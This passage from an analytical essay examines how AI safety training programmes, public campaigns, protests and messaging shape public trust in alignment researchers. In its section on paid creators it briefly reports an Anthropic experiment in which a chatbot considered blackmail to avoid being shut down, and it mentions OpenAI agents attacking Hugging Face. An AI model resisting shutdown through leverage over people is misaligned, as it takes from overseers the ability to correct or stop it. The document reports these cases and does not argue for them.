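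A majority vote among AI researchers would be an odd way to settle the question, because their expertise varies. A specialist in image recognition may never have studied how a highly capable system could escape control, while Hubinger works on alignment full-time. But people who already think AI could kill everyone are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so high estimates among alignment researchers partly reflect who joins the field. A fair news report would describe Hubinger's 10% estimate as the view of a senior specialist and add that most AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were more concerned about other issues.

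### How people respond when scientists speak out

Researchers sometimes worry that campaigning will make the public trust them less. Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, tested this on 8,441 people in ten countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Brazil. One of the hypotheses they recorded before running the experiment was that activism would lower trust.

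Each participant read four short news items about fictitious scientists, one each in materials science, genetics, economics and education. In some versions, chosen at random, the scientist had spoken out publicly about the issue and often discussed it on social media. Participants then answered six questions rating the scientist and the research on a scale from 1 to 4.

Participants rated the outspoken scientists as slightly more honest, by 0.028 points, and were slightly more willing, by 0.020 points, to let their research influence political decisions. Activism had no significant effect on how competent or responsible the scientists seemed, on whether the research seemed trustworthy, or on support for funding it. The abstract's claim that people perceive activist scientists as "more trustworthy" is generous, given how small and partial these effects are. In separate analyses by country,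 activism raised trust in the scientist in Singapore and trust in the research in Turkey, but lowered trust in the research in Poland. It had no significant effect in the other seven countries, including the United States.

So speaking out seems to do little harm when the subject is uncontroversial. The experiment had no item about AI, and the scientists in it shared good news, such as a material that stores heat for later use, while Coxon was telling people that his former employers might get them killed. Younger-Khan and colleagues also avoided politically divisive subjects, whereas President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. The fall in trust among Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden may be a better guide to what happens once a warning becomes associated with one side.

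Participants also saw only one scientist per item, so the results don't show what happens when experts contradict each other in public, as they did in September. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Such disagreement might make people doubt the whole field, or reassure them that nobody is enforcing an official line. It could also lower their confidence in the warning without changing their opinion of the people who gave it, a difference that a single question about trust wouldn't detect.

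Checking for conflicts of interest doesn't resolve the dispute. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, and Huang runs one that sells the chips to train them, so a layperson has reason to discount what both men say. The university researchers in the London survey mostly have less money at stake, but many of them have never worked on the systems that frighten Coxon.

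## Training programmes that bring newcomers into the field

Alignment researchers usually start out as students, software engineers or scientists in other subjects, with friends who know nothing about AI safety. Training programmes strongly influence which students, engineers and scientists enter the field. They also teach thousands of people who will never work in it but could explain it to a friend.

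### From an online course to a research fellowship

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, sorts dozens of programmes by how much preparation they require. The author filled in the grid with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and admits the placements are debatable. The post places BlueDot Impact's courses in the introductory stage, the ARENA engineering course one stage up, and the MATS research fellowship in the most competitive stage.

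BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. People take its free online courses in groups. According to BlueDot, each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people begin with a course on AI strategy that is open to all backgrounds. The technical course requires a basic understanding of how developers train language models. BlueDot's *About us* reports that 400 people took the first AI safety course in 2022 and that the total for all courses, including biosecurity, has passed 10,000. BlueDot says, without naming the donors, that it has raised $71 million. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to help people change careers.

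ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is for people who need stronger technical skills. MATS recommends it to applicants who want to improve their machine learning engineering, and people can also study ARENA's materials on their own. Transformer names both programmes among those funded by the field's usual small group of donors.

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, pairs each fellow with a senior researcher for about 12 weeks of full-time work, usually in Berkeley or London. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and money for computing. Fellows who do well can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months.

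MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the selection for summer 2026. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants. MATS then used AI-graded scores to reduce the pool to 804. Mentors considered these applicants for their own projects and ranked 189 as people they would like to work with. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

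The donations that MATS lists for 2025 in *Financial Transparency* add up to about $20.9 million. Of this, 96% came from two donors that work closely together, Coefficient Giving ($15.5 million) and the foundation Good Ventures ($4.6 million). MATS tells applicants that it has no financial stake in the AI industry. OpenAI donated access to its products worth about $120,000 in March 2026, but that is tiny next to the cash donations. A more serious conflict of interest is that many fellows hope to work for the companies whose staff supervise them and write their references.

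### Whether MATS applications rose twentyfold

Transformer's claim that applications rose about twentyfold in three years is roughly consistent with MATS's own figures. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and the discussion below it, MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gives an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022, the first programme with open applications, and 4.3% for summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98. Dividing fellows by acceptance rate gives the approximate number of applicants:

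- summer 2022: 31 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 94;
- summer 2025: 98 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2,280.

That is a 24-fold rise, but the 4.3% rate is based on everyone who applied at the first stage. Kidd says the rate was about 7% among those who completed every stage, which implies 1,400 complete applications. If the 2022 rate was also based only on complete applications, the rise was about 15-fold.

The increase looks so large partly because the programme began with fewer than a hundred applicants. Kidd has also put the growth in applications at 1.8 times a year, which would be only about sixfold over three years. The 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 were slightly fewer than the estimate for the previous summer, although some people may have waited for the autumn programme that MATS had added. Applications show how many people want to join the field, though some people apply several times, but they are a poor measure of how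 many others have heard of it.

### What the programmes count as success

BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, which would be 2,500 people if the rate held for all 10,000. But BlueDot also says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, so its graduates would have to make up most of them. More likely, "impactful" covers a wide range of jobs, or the 25% applies only to some courses. The figure also does not show how many graduates would have found such jobs without the course.

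According to MATS, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and the programme has produced more than 215 publications. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 responses, which it warns came mostly from engaged and successful alumni. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and validation mattered more is true only if the other three answers are combined.

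In an earlier survey by MATS, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

None of these figures measures trust among outsiders. BlueDot could measure it fairly cheaply. When a course has more suitable applicants than places, BlueDot could award the last places by lottery and survey friends of the winners and losers some months later. Comparing the two groups of friends would show whether graduates change their friends' opinions of the field.

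### Who takes part

The best public data on participants are about gender. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four cohorts, the last in summer 2026. Among people who completed an application and gave their gender, the share of women rose from 24% to 31%. Women's share of those who met the mentors' standard was 30% in the earliest cohort and 28% in the latest. Only 47 people met the standard in the earliest cohort and 107 in the latest, so the small fall could easily be chance. Men and women had similar success rates, which suggests that women are scarce mainly because fewer apply.

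MATS takes undergraduates, PhD students, engineers and policy professionals. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by someone who got in with no machine learning experience on their résumé. But according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, applicants in practice need some tangible research output, which favours people who can afford to do unpaid research first.

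None of the three programmes appears to publish a full breakdown of participants by country, or say how many were effective altruists before they joined. MATS has looked for applicants beyond the movement, for example by advertising on a mailing list for language researchers. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also mentioned it on his YouTube and TikTok channels in 2023, but MATS had not seen a massive influx of applicants from there when it reported on the effort.

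Some established members of the community think that newcomers now care too little about its central worry, existential risk from AI. One commenter on Kidd's post claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might pose such a risk. Another, who had attended two MATS programmes, agreed that some fellows had hardly thought about it but said most were very concerned. Kidd replied that fellows' technical ability had consistently improved.

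A third commenter suggested that most people with a long-standing interest had applied to the early programmes, so later ones drew more on everyone else. If so, MATS is bringing in people from outside the community, and the change the critic sees as a decline could make the field less insular. That would not automatically improve the field's judgement, because someone who has never considered existential risk can't yet offer an independent opinion on it.

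The main programmes are still concentrated in a few places. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and most of its staff work there or in London. There are also routes into the field elsewhere. EA Crux Project's *AI Safety Training Programs* mentions a doctoral training centre at York, and other routes include a group called Safe AI Netherlands and a governance fellowship in South-East Asia. Students also run their own groups, and a programme called Pathfinder supports the organisers. A fellow who moves to Berkeley joins many other alignment researchers, but a doctoral student who spends several years in York could become the only one that many local people know.

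### How many people could know a course graduate

BlueDot has about 17 graduates for every technical safety researcher, which means many more people should know a graduate than a researcher. The earlier estimate for researchers assumed that each American has 600 acquaintances, drawn at random from a population of 340 million. On the same assumptions, about 1 American in 57 would know at least one graduate if all 10,000 lived in the United States.

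That is far too generous, because about 25% of graduates may have taken jobs in the field, if BlueDot's figure holds for all of them, and should be counted as researchers. Many of the rest live abroad. BlueDot gives no national breakdown, so in the table half are assumed to live in the United States, as are half of the 600 researchers, to keep the comparison fair.

| Who counts | Number in the United States | People each one reaches | Chance that an American is one of those people |
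|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates, if none live abroad | 10,000 | 600 | 1 in 57 |
| Graduates without a job in the field, if none live abroad | 7,500 | 600 | 1 in 76 |
| Graduates without a job in the field, if half live abroad | 3,750 | 600 | 1 in 152 |
| The same graduates, if each tells 30 people | 3,750 | 30 | 1 in 3,020 |
| Technical researchers, if half live abroad | 300 | 600 | 1 in 1,890 |

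The fourth row makes the biggest difference. A researcher's acquaintances will often know roughly what she does for a living, but few people tell 600 acquaintances about a 30-hour online course. If each graduate tells only 30 people, fewer Americans know of a graduate than know a researcher. Each graduate would have to tell 48 people for the two numbers to be equal. The 30 is a guess, and not all of a researcher's acquaintances know what she does, so the two numbers may be similar.

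Social overlap would reduce all these figures, though it probably reduces the figure for graduates less, because people can take an online course without moving near other students. MATS's unsuccessful applicants, of whom there were 2,077 in summer 2026 alone, could also add to the second ring. Many must know the subject well enough to explain it, though some have probably taken a BlueDot course and have already been counted.

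A graduate of a training programme can explain why it is hard to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor, which helps a friend who has only seen the idea in headlines. She is less able to vouch for the researchers, because she may never have worked with one. Her agreement with them is also weak evidence that they are right if she learned the subject from a course they recommended.

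Online courses are a much cheaper way than fellowships to give more people an acquaintance who understands alignment research. BlueDot has raised about $7,000 for each person it has trained, including money for grants and any unspent funds. MATS supported about 200 fellows a year before its recent expansion, so its 2025 donations come to roughly $100,000 per fellow, although some of that money may have been for later programmes.

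### Whether the programmes recruit too many of the same people

The forum user guneyulasturker cites the field's training as an example of flawed field-building because it has become "over-optimized for researchers". At MATS, 107 of the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 had applied to the empirical research track, though some had also applied to other tracks. Kidd thinks the field also gives too little status to people who found organisations or train others. A field that mostly rewards research will have few people whose job is to talk to the public.

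The way MATS selects fellows also gives some support to critics who call the field insular. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference, and it recommended pointing such references out to mentors. Once fellows have started, mentors rate them partly on "mission alignment", according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Almost half of the rejection letters in the forum post recommended BlueDot, so rejected applicants are often sent back to the same network.

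In MATS's data, references from people who have supervised safety research were only modestly related to fellows' later ratings, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. There is a good reason to favour these references, since supervisors should know who is good at the work, but they seem to help applicants get in more than they help MATS identify the best researchers.

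Defenders of the programmes reply that the field needed technical researchers most. MATS calls reducing the risks of powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. The Cognitive Revolution reports that safety organisations have historically most wanted "iterators", people who develop existing ideas through experiments. Kidd concedes that the result is a "highly elite set of programs and job market", which he blames on a shortage of founders, field-builders and grant-makers. He hopes the field will broaden.

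This defence was more persuasive in 2022, when the field was much smaller. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* now thinks a lot of talent is being wasted, and that applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours competing for a single job. There can be many beginners but few experienced researchers to supervise them. Demand is also changing as organisations grow and AI does more of the programming. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders.

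MATS could probably admit a wider range of people without lowering its standards. In three cohorts, information from the application explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. When mentors can't tell which of two borderline applicants will do better research, they lose little by choosing the one from a town where nobody has met an alignment researcher, or the one who is better at explaining the work to people in such towns.

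## Campaigns and messengers aimed at the general public

To reach people who don't apply to training programmes, campaigners have tried a book, online videos, street protests and conversations between neighbours. Most of these efforts are new. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that, over the past decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The newer campaigns have counted views and marchers, but none appears to have measured whether anyone came to trust alignment researchers more.

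### A book for general readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They wanted to persuade ordinary readers that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop companies from building it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls this a hard turn towards public outreach by people who had long treated it as a distraction.

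The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Soares was still touring with it the following spring. In February 2026, he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. The book got attention, but none of this shows what readers concluded, and many of the buyers were probably already worried about AI.

A book gives readers a full argument, which a headline rarely does. But as Goldman warned, someone who follows an argument may still be unable to judge it. A reader who finds Yudkowsky and Soares convincing may not know the best replies to them.

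### Paying people who already have an audience

The Frame Fellowship trains online creators to make content about AI safety. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the fellowship's founder writes that he wanted to expand "reach and trust" beyond the existing community. The first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2026. At least 60% of their content had to be about AI's impact on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

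The founder reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 per piece. He calls the programme a success but gives no measure of trust. The view count also overstates the programme's reach, because one person can account for many views and some views may last only a few seconds.

Paying creators who already have an audience does get views. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The sponsorship gave ControlAI access to people who trust Green, but he wasn't vouching for its main claim. He told the Inquirer's reporters that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

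Chasing views can also reduce trust. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, but after he found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, it reached 10 million views. Some of those viewers may feel misled if they learn that nobody was in danger.

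Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a looser programme, partly funded by MIRI, that brought nearly 60 creators to Berkeley in July 2026 and required them to post a video every day on any subject. One organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. Another said he would encourage fellows to argue against taking existential risk seriously if they felt that way, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that did. Viewers who assume that the creators reached their opinions independently would overestimate how much separate support those opinions have.

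### Marches against the AI race

On 21 March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted each company's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other leading company did the same. The march was also meant to reach the general public through the press.

Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters, while Transformer put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The organisers' event page, Stop The AI Race (2026), lists 189 attendees, which probably reflects online registrations. According to Futurism, the organiser Michaël Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in US history, which may be true because earlier ones were tiny.

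Later protests in San Francisco were no larger, judging by Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports larger crowds in Britain.

| Protest in 2026 | Main demand | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, February | Company heads should support a pause | More than 300 | Yeni Şafak |
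| San Francisco, 21 March | Company heads should commit to a joint pause | Dozens, perhaps up to 200 | Campbell; Transformer |
| San Francisco, 17 September | A pause and a global treaty | Dozens | Africanews |
| San Francisco, 20 October, as part of a national walkout | A freeze until the public and Congress can set rules | About two dozen | KQED |
| London, November | A pause and tighter regulation | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

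Nobody seems to have measured whether the marches changed anyone's opinion. Their effect on the companies is also unclear. The organisers point out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, four months after they protested outside his company to ask for one. In September, Amodei and Altman called for the industry to pace itself, which put both closer to the marchers' position than they had been in March. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and more than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter, so the marches probably weren't the main reason.

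### John Sherman's plan for ordinary people to speak

John Sherman worked in television and video production in Baltimore for decades and says he knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He now runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now and wants to build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. He thinks AI safety researchers sound to audiences like strangers speaking a foreign language. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues for going to town halls, unions and churches.

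Of the four efforts, Sherman's comes closest to connecting the public to the field through someone they know. It is also the least developed and for now remains an idea, since Transformer gives no number of surrogates and reports no results.

Evidence for the general approach dates from the 1940s, when research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that voters were influenced mainly by talking to opinion leaders in their own communities. But voters usually already know something about the candidates, while a surrogate who has never met an alignment researcher can't vouch for one.

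The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down once it understood the risk.

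The center could dismiss an employee. Nobody could dismiss thousands of volunteers, and listeners might blame alignment researchers for what one of them said.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. A blog in his name also discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

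Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had also condemned violence the previous November, after a reported threat led OpenAI to lock down its offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop The AI Race had promised a nonviolent protest in March.

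Lehane's company is among those the campaigners want governments to restrain, so he has an interest in discrediting them. But his argument has some merit, because a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could come to think that violence against them is justified. If a campaign reaches millions of people, it would take only one such person to carry out an attack.

Transformer argues that political organising gives frightened people something better to do than turn to violence, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence we would expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

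The public reaction also complicates Lehane's account. People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside the field cheered it. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at the house. Anger at AI executives evidently has sources other than fear of extinction.

This could affect trust even though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone who first hears of AI safety in a crime report may not distinguish researchers from arsonists.

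### Which messages people respond to

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Existential risk came last among respondents' concerns about AI. About 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

People can worry about losing control of AI even if they rank it last, below concerns such as their children's jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control.

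Pew found something similar when it asked Americans to describe AI's main risks in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin that many feared AI would erode human abilities such as creativity and problem-solving. A notable share also mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so these people were already familiar with the idea of dangerous machines.

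In October 2025, about a month after the book came out, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message in such a test is

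(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling a quarter of the time and least compelling a quarter of the time, for a score of zero. A message picked as most compelling 35% of the time and least compelling 15% would score 0.2.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

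The method forces people to choose between messages, so it is good at ranking them. It can't show that any of them works, because the study had no control group and didn't check whether participants later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that concern with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down the average. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero.

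Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them or vary who was speaking. Someone might ignore a warning of extinction from a stranger but take it seriously from a sister, and no published experiment seems to have compared messengers on this subject. The conjoint experiment on doctors and vaccine advice suggests that the choice of messenger could matter.

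Critics in AI ethics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants across three experiments. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case. This is reassuring about individual readers, but talk of extinction could still divert legislators, who can pass only a limited number of bills.

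### Whether to build a broad coalition

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety needs allies who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He argues that Congress is bound to deal with AI and that organised groups of voters will shape what it does. Sherman agrees, and wants campaigners to seek out anyone worried about AI. Existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns, so on this view campaigners have little to lose by raising it alongside other issues.

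In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht replies that the field has two assets, its experts' credibility and the public's existing support for regulation, and that it could lose both by building a popular movement.

His first point is about goals. Useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, while movements tend to hold on to simple demands. A movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be making an unworkable demand today. There is also no visible measure of success, like a count of road deaths, to keep members focused on catastrophic risk, so causes with more popular appeal could take over.

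Goldman also thinks that funding a movement makes public opinion less persuasive. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a ban on state AI laws, partly because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. He reasons that senators can't judge public anger from a protest that paid organisers would have staged whether or not the public was angry.

Leicht expects the public and politicians to judge researchers by the movement's worst moments. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht reads it as showing that this works only when people see the two as clearly separate. AI safety groups often share donors, which makes separation hard. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful. She cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. Her group believes they also helped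 more moderate campaigners win policy changes.

The protests of 2026 are a rough test of both sides' claims. Talk of extinction apparently drew hundreds of people to a protest in London, something McCoy says it won't do. The writer Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march in July because its demand was narrow. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, he writes that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The October walkout, with its much broader message, drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco. However, it took place on a working day and in about 50 cities at once, so turnout in one city is weak evidence of its total support.

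Leicht's fear that other causes will take over also has some support. According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, students there focused on surveillance and hiring. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organiser who wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. But the organisers' own page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, still raised existential risk. It quotes a warning, apparently Hubinger's, that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%, and lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside the union National Nurses United. The nurse in Ohio might hear an alignment researcher's estimate from a union long before she meets anyone who could explain it.

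No poll has tracked trust in alignment researchers during these campaigns, so Leicht's claim about credibility is still a guess. Public support for regulation, the other asset he discusses, was still very high in September.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht favours narrow groups that speak for their own members, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes parents who rallied in seven cities in November against Google's AI tools in schools. They seem to be this kind of group, since they know what their children see on school laptops and nobody needs to wonder whether they have a hidden motive.

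Sherman's version runs that risk. He says openly that existential risk is his main concern and that jobs and data centres are "side roads" to it. A neighbour who joins a campaign over a data centre, then finds that its leaders mainly fear extinction, may feel used. Campaigners can avoid this by saying at the start what worries them most, even if that message tests badly.

### Asking the public what it thinks

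All of these campaigns are based on the assumption that experts already know the answer and the public needs to hear it. Rogers thinks many technical people underestimate how well the public can handle complex subjects, and some projects have tried asking the public for its views instead.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an AI model. Participants voted online on one another's suggestions and could add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The researchers combined the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules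 and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude. The company decided how to turn the votes into rules and which rules to keep.

A citizens' assembly gives people more time and lets them question experts face to face. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents, chosen by lot, who discussed AI over three weekends and drafted recommendations for European policymakers. If alignment researchers and their critics both spoke at such an assembly, participants could watch how each side handled hard questions, which few people outside the field get to do.
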